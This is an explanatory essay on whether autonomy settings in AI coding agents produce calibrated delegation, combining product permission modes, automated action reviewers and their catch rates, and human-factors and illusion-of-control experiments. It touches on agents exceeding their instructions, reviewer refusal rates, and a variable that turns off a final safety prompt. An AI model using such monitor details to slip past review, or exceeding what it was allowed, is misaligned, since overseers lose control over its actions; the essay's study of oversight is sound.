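# Do user-adjustable autonomy settings in AI agents produce calibrated delegation?

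## What autonomy settings are and what calibrated delegation means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, opening web pages or sending messages. Many agents have an autonomy setting, which lets the user decide how many of these actions the agent may take without permission. At one extreme, the user approves every command before it runs, and at the other, the agent works through the whole task alone. Coding agents have especially elaborate autonomy settings. They often work on a programmer's own machine, where they can access the programmer's passwords and can delete a directory as easily as they can run a test.

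Calibrated delegation means granting an agent more autonomy where it is reliable and its errors would do little harm, and less elsewhere. Reliability is the share of the agent's actions of a given kind that are correct and stay within what the user asked for. There is a good argument for letting users choose the level of autonomy, since they know how much a mistake would harm them, have watched the agent work, and can give it more freedom on the tasks it does well. But they may also pick a setting once, out of impatience, or keep the vendor's default, and gain little more than a feeling of control. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and answering it requires first knowing what the settings do and what good use of them would look like.

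### What users can choose

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six permission modes for its coding agent, Claude Code. In Manual mode, only reads run without a permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before it runs. In acceptEdits mode, file edits and common file commands inside the project folder also run without a prompt. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, but it cannot edit anything until the user approves. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The dontAsk mode refuses any action the user has not approved in advance, which suits unattended scripts. The bypassPermissions mode runs nearly everything immediately. Anthropic has made auto the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan, so users who never change the setting now normally get automated review.

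Users can also change the setting from the prompt itself. When the agent wants to run a project's tests in Manual mode, Claude Code shows the user the command and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; no. The second answer creates an allow rule, a standing permission for one type of action, which Claude Code applies in every later session in that project. Users can also write allow rules by hand and add "ask" and "deny" rules, which take precedence over them. Small differences in wording can greatly change what a rule allows. A rule for `git log *` covers only commands that display a project's history, while a rule for `git *` covers every command of the version-control program git, including those that discard work. A rule for `python *` covers any program written in Python, which could do almost anything.

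Approving a plan also sets the agent's level of autonomy. Once the plan is ready, the user can accept it and let the agent proceed in auto mode, accept it and review each edit, or send the agent back to planning.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, has two separate autonomy settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a sandbox mode sets what a command can technically reach (by default, the project folder and no network), and an approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. The desktop app reduces the combinations to three options: "Ask for approval", an approve-for-me mode that appears in the settings as Auto-review, and "Full access". Users have to enable the last two before they appear in the menu. GitHub's Copilot has three similar modes, which GitHub (2026) labels manual, assisted and allow-all.

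| Type of setting | Claude Code | Codex |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Approve each action | Manual: everything beyond reading needs approval, with few exceptions | "Ask for approval": network access and anything outside the project folder need approval |
| Approve a plan | plan: no edits until the user accepts the proposal | read-only mode, for planning without changes |
| Allow rules | patterns such as `npm test *` | rules for command prefixes |
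| Automated review | auto | Auto-review |
| Bypass | bypassPermissions | "Full access": no sandbox, no approvals |

Automated review is the newest of these. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) says it was motivated by approval fatigue, in which constant prompts lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Before auto mode, users who wanted to avoid this could use a sandbox, which was safe but laborious to configure, or a flag that turned off all prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the new mode as a "middle path".

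The products differ in how they handle a doubtful action. Copilot's reviewing model approves only requests that are clearly safe and passes the rest to the user. Claude Code's classifier blocks the action and returns the reason to the agent, which looks for another way to proceed. The user starts seeing prompts again only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex handles doubtful actions much like Claude Code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer refused 7 of the other 720, and only 3 of those 7 ended with the agent stopping to ask a person. With manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720.

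The first time a user starts an interactive session in bypass mode, Claude Code shows a warning dialog asking them to accept responsibility for what follows. Once they accept, the dialog doesn't appear in later sessions. Anthropic advises using the mode only in containers and virtual machines, where the agent cannot damage the host computer. A few actions still trigger a prompt or a refusal, including commands that would delete the user's home directory. Users can turn off that prompt with a variable called `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

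### Scales of automation and their critics

The idea of ranking such arrangements is much older than language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In the best-known version of their scale, the person does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves, which is roughly what a permission prompt does. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. (Claude Code has a countdown too, with the opposite outcome: in auto and bypass modes, if a terminal prompt about deleting a critical directory gets no answer for two minutes, the program refuses the command.)

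Later researchers asked who should change the system's level of automation. In adaptable automation the human operator chooses the level, while in adaptive automation the system changes it, for instance when it detects that the operator has too much to do. Autonomy settings are mostly adaptable, but auto mode has a small adaptive element because it returns to prompting the user after repeated blocks.

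*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator does the planning, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares planning and work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives feedback and direction but no longer does the work directly. The approver is the fourth level, and the observer is the highest. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. It also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. Codex's two controls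 correspond closely to these concepts, the approval policy to autonomy and the sandbox to agency.

The paper's framework is for developers, who set an agent's autonomy level when they design it. An autonomy setting lets the user make part of that decision, and the framework's roles fit this case less neatly. A user who is prompted before every command spends their time approving actions. "Approver" is the second-highest level on the paper's scale, but this user's agent has very little autonomy by the paper's own definition.

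Some researchers doubt that any single scale is of much use. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which had concluded that more automation helps while everything runs normally and hurts once the automation fails. Only four of the 18 had used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four, added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, and examined the rank correlation between the level of automation and routine performance, where 1 means that performance always rose with the level and −1 means that it always fell. The correlation was 1 for airline pilots, −0.82 for military personnel routing drones, and 0 in the other three experiments. Five small, dissimilar experiments cannot rule out a pattern, and Jamieson and Skraaning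 accept that levels may predict performance on simple tasks, but there is little sign that they do so for complex work.

Their evidence from practice seems more telling for agents. They quote an aviation working group, which found that several airlines began with rigid levels of automation for their pilots and later abandoned those levels. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight-management computer independently, in combinations that don't fit a single scale from less to more automation. Coding agents also have settings that vary independently. Codex can run with a policy of never asking for approval and a read-only sandbox, or with a policy of asking and a sandbox that lets it edit the whole project. The first setup never interrupts the user but can't change anything, so it ranks as more autonomous if we count prompts and less autonomous if we look at what the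 agent can do. For the same reason, the name of a mode isn't enough to show that a user is careless, since bypass mode may be sensible inside a container with nothing valuable in it.

### From calibrated trust to calibrated delegation

If a ladder of levels is not a suitable yardstick, we need another way to describe whether a setting fits the agent. Most of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 paper by the human-factors engineers Lee and See. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It then distinguishes several ways in which trust can match or fail to match what the automation can do.

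A person's trust in a system is calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. Overtrust, which exceeds those capabilities, leads to misuse, while distrust, which falls short of them, leads people to leave useful automation unused. Similarly, delegation is calibrated when the autonomy a user grants matches the agent's reliability. A user who lets an unreliable agent deploy software unsupervised delegates too much, while one who reads every line of an agent's spelling corrections probably delegates too little.

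Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust. In delegation, resolution is how much the autonomy setting changes with the agent's reliability. Suppose an agent gets 999 of 1,000 test edits right but only 950 of 1,000 database changes, so its database changes go wrong fifty times as often. A user who supervises both almost the same way has poor resolution, even if the setting suits the agent on average.

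Trust has functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions and modes of a system instead of the whole system, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. A user delegates with functional specificity by letting the agent run tests freely but requiring approval for commands that publish code. Temporal specificity would mean tightening the setting when the agent moves to an unfamiliar project, or loosening it after a better model arrives. With a menu of three modes, a user can adjust the setting over time but can hardly separate one kind of action from another. Allow rules can make that separation, but a saved rule stays in place until someone removes it.

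Delegation differs from trust in two ways. First, trust is an attitude, and Lee and See stress that it does not determine reliance, which is a behaviour also affected by time pressure and effort. A developer may distrust an agent and still switch off its approval prompts to meet a deadline. Another may trust it completely but approve each command because an employer insists. What people say about their trust is therefore weak evidence of how they delegate. Second, delegation should also depend on the stakes, whereas Lee and See's calibration compares trust with capability alone. An agent that is equally reliable at deleting scratch files and customer records should have less freedom with the customer records.

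### When a prompt is worth its cost

The stakes enter through a short calculation. Take one kind of action. Without a prompt, the expected loss per action is the error rate times the cost of an error. With a prompt, the user pays the cost of reviewing every time, and still suffers the errors that the review misses. The catch rate is the share of harmful or unauthorized actions that a reviewer blocks, so the loss that remains is the error rate times (1 − catch rate) times the cost of an error. Subtract one total from the other, and the prompt is worth having when

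error rate × catch rate × cost of an error > cost of reviewing.

The value of a review depends heavily on how often the user catches errors. In an invented example, an agent makes a harmful error once in 200 actions, an error costs $400 to repair, and a review costs $0.50, about thirty seconds of someone's time at $60 an hour. Without review, the expected loss is $2 per action. A user who catches 90% of errors saves an average of $1.80 per review, which is more than the review costs. At a catch rate of 10%, the saving is only $0.20, and the user would do better to let the actions run. Reviews break even at a catch rate of 25%.

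By the same numbers, the attentive user should stop reviewing once the agent's error rate falls below 1 in 720 actions, and the inattentive user once it falls below 1 in 80. If the agent goes wrong once in 200 actions, the attentive user should keep the prompts and the inattentive user should not, even though the agent and the work are identical. The right setting depends on the user's attention as well as on the agent, which makes calibration harder because people would also have to judge their own vigilance. The catch rate can be very low. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands.

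Inattentive users have alternatives to bypass mode, including automated review and sandboxing. The same inequality applies to automated review, with the model's catch rate and cost in place of the human's. In the example, a model that catches 80% of errors at one cent per review saves a net $1.59 per action, compared with $1.30 for the attentive human, even though it misses twice as many errors. A sandbox instead reduces the cost of an error by limiting what a bad command can reach.

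The rule ignores the value lost when a user refuses a good action, and what a user learns about the agent by reading its requests. It uses an average cost, which is a poor guide where one error in a thousand could ruin a company. It also treats prompts as independent, which they probably are not. Habituation, the decline in attention as a prompt repeats, means that every unnecessary prompt lowers the catch rate on the necessary ones. If fewer prompts raised the second user's catch rate from 10% to 50%, each remaining prompt would go from losing $0.30 to gaining $0.50. A user may therefore be safer overall with fewer prompts, provided the remaining ones are those that matter.

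### What would count as evidence

The catch rate is the hardest term in the rule to observe, and the approval rate, the share of permission prompts that users allow, does not reveal it. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, while someone who presses "yes" without looking approves 100%. Users also refuse requests because they dislike the agent's approach or have changed their minds, and these refusals easily hide the 0.1-point difference. Anthropic reports an approval rate of 97% for Claude Code. That rate could come from a person who refuses 3% of requests at random, and so catches 3% of the dangerous ones, or from a person who catches every dangerous request and refuses another 2.9% as a matter of taste.

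OpenAI's automated reviewer is a real example of this. It approved 713 of 720 requests in the snapshot above, about 99%, but Trębacz and colleagues found that it refused 90.3% of synthetic test cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. That refusal rate may not carry over exactly to ordinary work. A human who approved 99% of requests would look like someone who had stopped reading them. The only way to learn whether a human or model reviewer is still checking requests is to include some already known to be harmful and count the refusals.

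If delegation is calibrated, users would change their settings as the agent's reliability changes. To test this, researchers could lower the agent's reliability on one type of task, hold everything else constant, and see whether users tighten the setting for that task and relax it once the agent recovers. In ordinary use, they could look for people who let low-stakes, reversible actions run but keep prompts on high-stakes ones, and compare those choices with an independent measure of how often the agent errs at each. People who can adjust the setting should also lose less to errors and review time combined than similar people whose setting is fixed. If they do no better, adjusting the setting has achieved little, even if each change looked sensible.

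If an autonomy setting gave users only a feeling of control, they would report more comfort or confidence when they have it, but their choices about what to delegate would not follow the agent's reliability, and their losses would not fall. The clearest sign would be that users gained just as much comfort from a control that, unknown to them, did nothing. That would be an illusion of control in the strict sense, which means believing one has more influence over an outcome than one does.

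Much of the behavior seen in practice is consistent with both calibrated and uncalibrated delegation. Users who grant more autonomy as they gain experience may have learned that the agent is reliable or grown tired of approval prompts, and the agent may also have improved. Even a setting that suits the agent perfectly is weak evidence of the user's judgment if it was the product's default.

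## Operators choosing automation levels in simulated control rooms

Human-factors researchers let people choose a level of automation, and recorded their choices, well before coding agents existed. In these experiments, the experimenter sets how reliable the automation is and can see whether the level people choose changes with it, which is hard to test on ordinary users.

### The Fribourg experiments

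Psychologists at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland ran a series of experiments on adaptable automation. In their process-control studies, participants managed the air in a simulated spacecraft cabin. *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, which used a related version of the software, describes the operator's task as keeping oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure and temperature within target ranges. Automatic controllers normally do this, but when one fails, the operator has to take over by hand, which can be difficult.

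The Fribourg participants had more practice than most experimental subjects. They typically trained for three hours and then worked for two and a half to four more hours. They could choose among as many as six automation levels and switch at any time.

*How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pooled five of the experiments, with 154 operators. About 95% of them used one level more than half the time, whereas an even split among six levels would have given each about 17%. They strongly preferred intermediate levels to the extremes. Most rarely switched levels, and when they did, they usually moved only slightly up or down.

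People given a wide choice of automation levels mostly picked one and kept it. They may have chosen well, since a well-calibrated operator will also find the right level and stay there if the automation is equally reliable throughout a session. Their preference for intermediate levels is also hard to interpret. An intermediate level may have suited the task best, because it takes over much of the work but leaves the operator able to catch mistakes. Or people may pick the middle of any menu because it looks like the safe choice. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary the automation's reliability and see whether people change levels.

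One Fribourg experiment with forty participants varied the automation's reliability. The automation was right either 100% or 50% of the time in training, and either 100% or 60% of the time in the test session. Most participants seldom switched automation levels, and most chose one that took over most tasks but left the decisions to them, much as a permission prompt does. Low reliability in the test session reduced their performance and self-confidence. Reliability in training had little effect on performance or complacency (checking the automation too little), though complacency did appear when the system was highly reliable.

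The researchers concluded that operators can adapt to a change in reliability. Since the operators rarely changed level, they must have adapted, if at all, mostly through the level they first picked or how closely they then checked the automation. Checking matters for autonomy settings because an operator who keeps the final decision can examine suggestions carefully when the system is poor and accept them with little scrutiny when it is good. This changes the operator's catch rate, in the terms of the rule for prompts, but not the setting. A record of settings would not show these changes in checking, including the complacency, in which the operator has in effect delegated more than the setting shows.

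### Do the choices follow reliability?

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, tested 17 military aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. In a computer simulation, each aviator handled four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, responding to communications and monitoring a system. They could turn automation on or off separately for each task, and an on-screen prompt suggested turning it on when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable.

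The aviators used the automation at similar rates in both conditions. Neither their general propensity to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted their use of it. Their use of it varied widely by task. They turned it on without a prompt in 59 of 68 trials for resource management and 51 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

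These aviators decided when to use the automation based on the demands of the task more than on its reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that they may have considered both 70% and 90% reliability good enough. That judgment could well have been right. Greater use of the automation was associated with better performance, with the task score rising by about one point for each 10% increase in use. If a person handling four tasks at once would track the target correctly only 60% of the time, automation that does so 70% of the time is already worth using, and an improvement to 90% would not change the decision.

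The same reasoning applies to permission prompts. The attentive user in the earlier example, whose break-even point was one error in 720 actions, should keep the same setting if the agent improves from one error in 200 to one in 400. A fair test of calibration must therefore vary reliability across the point where the best choice changes. That point depends partly on how well people do the job themselves and how well they think they do it. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real-world automation system, describes earlier experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, in which participants turned to unreliable automation when faults kept them from managing the plant by hand.

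The aviators' result has other weaknesses. With 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in use. The lower reliability may also have been hard to notice, because the researchers produced it by changing how quickly the automation responded and how closely it kept to its targets, and the aviators had only five minutes at a time to judge it.

*The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes software that would allow a better test, because researchers can set the reliability of each task's automation separately. They could make the automation very reliable for communications and unreliable for tracking, then reverse the two and see whether aviators change which task they hand over. Differences between the tasks themselves could not explain such a change, so it would be good evidence of functional specificity.

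People do seem to respond to reliability when the gap is larger and the failures are obvious. *Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems*, a 2025 conference paper, used OpenMATB, a simulation descended from the same NASA software as the one the aviators used. Its 45 participants were divided into groups whose automation was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable. Each participant spent six minutes at each of five levels, from fully manual to fully automated, and after each one said which level they would have switched to if they could. They tended to favor a lower level of automation when they saw the system fail repeatedly.

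This is the pattern that calibrated delegation would produce, but the participants' answers had no consequences for them. They could say they preferred to do more by hand without taking on any extra work, whereas a pilot who switches off the automation immediately has another task to perform. The simulation also showed a visual indicator whenever the automation failed, so participants had much better information than most users of AI agents do.

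Stronger evidence that people respond to changes in reliability comes from robotics, where participants actually switched between autonomy modes. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had participants steer a robot through a slalom course as fast as they could without hitting obstacles, while handling other tasks. Participants could let the robot drive itself or share the driving with it. At certain points, the robot became less reliable and sometimes turned the wrong way. These drops in reliability affected how often and when participants switched modes, and how much they trusted the robot.

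When a robot heads for the wrong side of a gate, the driver can see the mistake and has to deal with it within seconds. The aviators' automation only became slower and less exact. Coding agents can fail in either way. A user will probably notice at once if the agent deletes the wrong folder, but may not discover a subtle error in a billing calculation for weeks. By then, the user may have given the agent more freedom because it seemed to be working.

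Even people who learn about every error may not revise their opinion of the system much. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 online participants to judge whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels. Participants could accept or reject an automated assistant's recommendation, and then saw the correct answer. In one condition the assistant's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% over 300 images, and in the other it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants reported their trust after every ten images.

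Trust did not follow reliability in either group. Participants who started with a reliable assistant trusted it more throughout, even after its advice became no better than chance. As the assistant got worse, their accuracy fell more steeply than the other group's rose, which suggests that they kept following its advice. Following a mediocre assistant was partly reasonable, because the images were split 51 to 49 between the colors and participants had little chance of judging them well by eye, but this hardly explains why their trust stayed the same. Participants could not choose a level of automation, so the experiment bears only on the judgment behind such a choice. Still, users who judge an agent mostly by the first few sessions will have trouble choosing a setting well later.

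Personal experience is also a statistically poor guide to reliability, even for an attentive user who sees every success and failure. After ten actions, a system that is 70% reliable has about a 15% chance of having failed no more than once, and a system that is 90% reliable has about a 26% chance of having failed at least twice, so a user could easily mistake one for the other in a short session. The problem is worse for agents that rarely fail. An agent that errs once in 100 actions on average has a 37% chance of completing its first 100 without an error, so a user could easily take it for one that errs once in 1,000.

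### What operators gain from having a choice

Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024) found in *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design* that people can benefit from being able to choose the level of automation even if they rarely change it. They ran the same online experiment twice, once with 93 novices and once with 126 air traffic controllers. Some participants had automation that only helped them analyze information, others had automation that extended to decisions, and a third group could switch between the two.

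The results were similar for novices and controllers. Having the choice could increase perceived autonomy, the sense of being free to decide how to do one's work, even when participants rarely switched. Participants were highly satisfied and viewed their role more positively, and their performance did not get worse or their workload increase. More satisfied participants also performed better, though performing well may have made them more satisfied.

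The finding shows that people can feel autonomous without using the setting. Their control was not an illusion, because the participants really could switch. But a company that asked its users whether they liked having an autonomy setting, and whether it made them feel in charge, could get enthusiastic answers from people who had not touched it since the first day.

An earlier Fribourg experiment had similar results. It compared three ways of setting the automation level in the simulated cabin, with 36 participants working partly in quiet and partly in noise. In one group the operator chose the level, in another the system changed it in response to events, and in the third the system changed it in response to the operator's performance. None of the three produced clearly better performance. The operators who chose for themselves were more self-confident and managed the system more actively.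 Those whose level depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety, possibly because the system took work away whenever they did badly.

Ranes and colleagues also argue for operator choice. Their aviators tended to leave the automation on longer when they turned it on unprompted than when they followed a prompt. The researchers take this as a sign that a sense of agency encourages sustained use. A simpler explanation is that people turn on automation unprompted for tasks they already intend to hand over, and accept a prompt to get through a difficult moment. The study did not randomly assign who turned the automation on, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

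### Is a personal level a good level?

A defender of adaptable automation can accept all of this and argue that the setting is meant to serve stable preferences. People differ in skill, in how well they divide their attention and in how much supervision they can tolerate. The forty Fribourg operators varied widely in the level they preferred, and the researchers saw this as a reason to offer a choice. On this view, a setting is like a car seat, which drivers can reasonably adjust once to fit themselves and then leave alone.

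Letting people choose their automation level would improve performance as well as comfort only if they picked levels at which they do well. *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they do. The researchers screened 303 students for attentional control, the ability to focus attention and shift it between tasks, and selected 18 with low scores and 18 with high scores. The students had to tell short flashes and tones from slightly longer ones, with help from automation that was right 90% of the time. They could choose among four levels, from doing everything themselves to letting the machine decide, with three seconds to veto its answer. The researchers told them to pick whatever would let them do each task best. In a second experiment, the researchers assigned the level.

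Students with poorer attentional control preferred more automation, so their preferences reflected a real difference between them. But participants performed better with an assigned level than with one they had chosen, and Thropp and colleagues conclude that the control people want may not match what they need. The comparison is between two experiments, so differences between the groups of participants might explain some of the gap. The menu for choosing a level may also have distracted participants, since it stayed on the screen throughout a task that required sustained attention.

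In a second case, from airport security, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, asked 140 people to search X-ray images of cabin bags for prohibited items. Some had an aid that marked the exact location of a suspected item, some had an aid that gave only a general warning, and some could switch freely between the two or turn the aid off. A control group of twenty had no aid. Marking the location clearly improved both accuracy and speed. The people who could choose did not benefit from the choice, although they could have selected this better aid at any time. They chose only the level they liked. The experiment also varied the aid's reliability, and people trusted the more reliable version more.

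In this task, a good default would have served people better than a menu. The same seems likely wherever one level is best for nearly everyone and the designer can identify it. It is less likely where the right level depends on something only the user knows, such as how much harm an error would do. The laboratory tasks almost entirely left out such private knowledge, because the experimenter set the penalty for an error and it did not vary with the participant's circumstances. None of these experiments shows how well people use such knowledge.

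Experience with the work does not seem to have much effect on which automation levels operators choose. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) compared 30 certified airport screeners with 31 students, and gave half of each group an aid with three levels. The screeners and students chose similar levels and switched about equally often. The aid was right on 75% of images. It raised false alarms and sometimes marked the wrong object, but it never missed a weapon, so its "no target" message was always correct. The two groups gave the aid similar trust ratings. The screeners followed its advice more often, but it improved only the students' detection.

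Only about fifteen of those screeners had the aid, and most of the other comparisons are also small. If the forty Fribourg operators divided evenly between the reliable and unreliable test sessions, each group had twenty people. With groups that size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The researchers could therefore have missed a useful shift in the operators' preferred level.

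The professionals were also new to the automation, though they were experts in the job. The screeners spent about an hour on the whole experiment and the aviators at most two. With months of use, people might learn where a system fails and adjust the automation level accordingly. They might equally stick with an early choice out of habit. Surveys of developers, who have used their agents for much longer, show a similar tendency to settle on a personal level of autonomy.

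## Experiments on the feeling of control

Rieth and colleagues found that people can feel more autonomous simply because they have a choice of automation levels, whether or not they use it. But a setting can make people feel more in control without making them more willing to delegate or changing their decisions. It can also make them more willing to delegate without leading them to delegate more than the system's reliability and the stakes justify. If they were delegating too little, delegating more would be an improvement.

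Psychologists have mostly studied the feeling itself, and much of that work goes back to an experiment with lottery tickets.

### Langer's lottery tickets

In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of success higher than the objective probability warrants. Langer predicted that people would form such expectations in games of pure chance if the games resembled tasks of skill, for instance by letting players make choices or compete.

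*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the best-known experiment on the feeling of control. Langer sold office workers $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Twenty-seven people picked their own ticket, and another 26 received tickets matched to the ones the first group had picked. Just before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back and asked each person to name a price. Those who had picked their ticket asked for an average of $8.67, and the others asked for an average of $1.96.

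The prices suggest that choosing a ticket made people think it was more likely to win, but prices can rise for other reasons. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that participants may have liked the player on the ticket, or feared regretting the sale if the ticket won. Even people who had no choice wanted almost twice what the ticket had cost, which an illusion caused by choosing cannot explain.

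Another of Langer's experiments shows how an illusion of control could lead people to turn down better odds. Some participants learned their three lottery numbers gradually over several days, and others learned all three at once. On the day of the draw, everyone could exchange their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of the people who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. The gradual group was also more confident of winning.

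Other researchers had trouble reproducing such effects. Clark and Wohl recount that a Canadian team struggled to do so with coin tosses and dice. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 paper in which Kühberger and colleagues failed to replicate Langer's finding and a related one in four experiments.

### Does choosing cause the illusion?

Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants in total, and registered their analysis plans in advance. In the first nine, some participants chose among options that were effectively identical, such as numbers in a fair lottery, while others received an option at random. Those who chose did not feel luckier. In one experiment, they rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.45 for the others. In another, participants could bet part of a 50-cent bonus on their number,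 and both groups bet 21 cents on average.

These results could mean that the measures were too crude, so the researchers tried one of them in a lottery where the choice mattered. The six numbers had different chances of winning, from 10% to 60%. People who could choose their number bet 25 cents, and people who received one at random bet 20 cents. When all six numbers had the same 35% chance, so that choosing gave no real control, both groups bet 18 cents.

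In four later experiments, choosers did seem to show an illusion of control. One of several boxes held a $1 bonus, and participants estimated the probability that theirs held it. With three boxes, choosers gave their box a 35.6% chance on average, and people with an assigned box gave theirs 32.1%.

Klusowski and colleagues suspected that some participants had favored a particular box from the start. Suppose that 30% of people believe one box has a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, while everyone else answers one third. If people can choose, the 30% take their favorite box, and the average estimate is 38.3%. If people receive a box at random, the average is 33.3%. Choosing would appear to raise confidence by five percentage points, even though nobody's estimate for any box had changed.

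The last two experiments tested this by asking some participants for estimates before they had a box. People's estimate for the box they thought most likely was no higher after they chose, as it should have been if choosing caused the illusion. In one of the two experiments, the average was 39.9% beforehand, 38.4% after choosing and 39.7% after a random assignment. In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people and also found no effect of choice. The share of people who gave the boxes unequal chances was 22.0% among those who chose a box, 22.2% among those assigned one and 20.7% among those who did not have one yet.

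Clark and Wohl are convinced that choosing alone changes very little, but they question whether this refutes Langer. Real lottery players often pick birthdays or avoid runs such as 1-2-3-4-5-6, so their beliefs guide their choices. Choice may still be one of several factors that strengthen the belief that a lottery involves more than chance. The 17 experiments also did not test some of Langer's other factors, including competition and active involvement.

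A run of early wins may also create an illusion of control. In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated a 1975 coin-tossing experiment online. People who won more often at the start thought they were better at predicting the tosses, though the effect was smaller than in the original. Similarly, Holland and Neyedli found that people who started with a reliable automated assistant kept trusting its advice after it got worse.

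The selection problem that Klusowski and colleagues identified also affects evidence about software. Suppose a vendor finds that users who switch to auto mode are more confident in their agent than users who stay in manual mode. Switching may have made them more confident, or they may have switched because they were already more confident. To find out, the vendor would have to assign modes at random, or at least measure confidence before anyone switched.

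### When people really do have control

Nobody can influence a lottery draw, so people can only err by overestimating their influence. *Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) asked whether people still overestimate their control when they have some. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins) describes a task from this research in which clicking a mouse sometimes changed the color of a screen. Participants overestimated their control when clicks worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it when clicks worked 85% of the time, and estimated it accurately when clicks always worked.

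Gino and colleagues conclude that people estimate their control imperfectly. Someone with no control can only overestimate it, while someone with 85% control has much more room to underestimate it. This doesn't explain why estimates were accurate at 100%, but people can probably tell easily when a click never fails. On this account, the illusion of control is mostly ordinary imprecision, which looks like a bias because researchers have studied it in situations where people have no control.

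Moore states on the Many Co-Authors page for *Keeping the illusion of control under control* that Gino handled all the data files. Researchers set up that site after accusations of data fabrication in other work by Gino, who denies them. Moore also reports that a direct replication of one of the paper's three experiments largely reproduced its results.

If the pattern holds for software, users could easily underrate an autonomy setting. Someone who doubts that their deny rules work may go on reading every harmless edit, even though the rules already block the dangerous commands. But whether users underrate their control depends on what they are supposed to control. A person who approves each command has complete control over which commands run and possibly very little over how much harm occurs. Anthropic's paid testers could have refused every dangerous command but let most of them run. People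 in that position may correctly believe they decide what runs and still greatly overestimate how much harm they prevent.

### Controls that do nothing

A dummy control is the cleanest way to separate the feeling of control from the effects of actual control. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment on people with panic disorder. Breathing air with added carbon dioxide can cause them severe anxiety. Researchers gave some patients a dial and told them it could reduce the carbon dioxide. Those patients had fewer panic symptoms and less anxiety, although the dial had no effect on the air.

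Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings*, looked for a similar effect in social media through an interview study and an online study with an experimental news feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

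Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, retested this with 762 people from a representative panel of US adults. Participants browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that showed a random part of the feed, and others had either no slider or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Vaccaro and colleagues had found a difference of about one point between a dummy slider and no slider.

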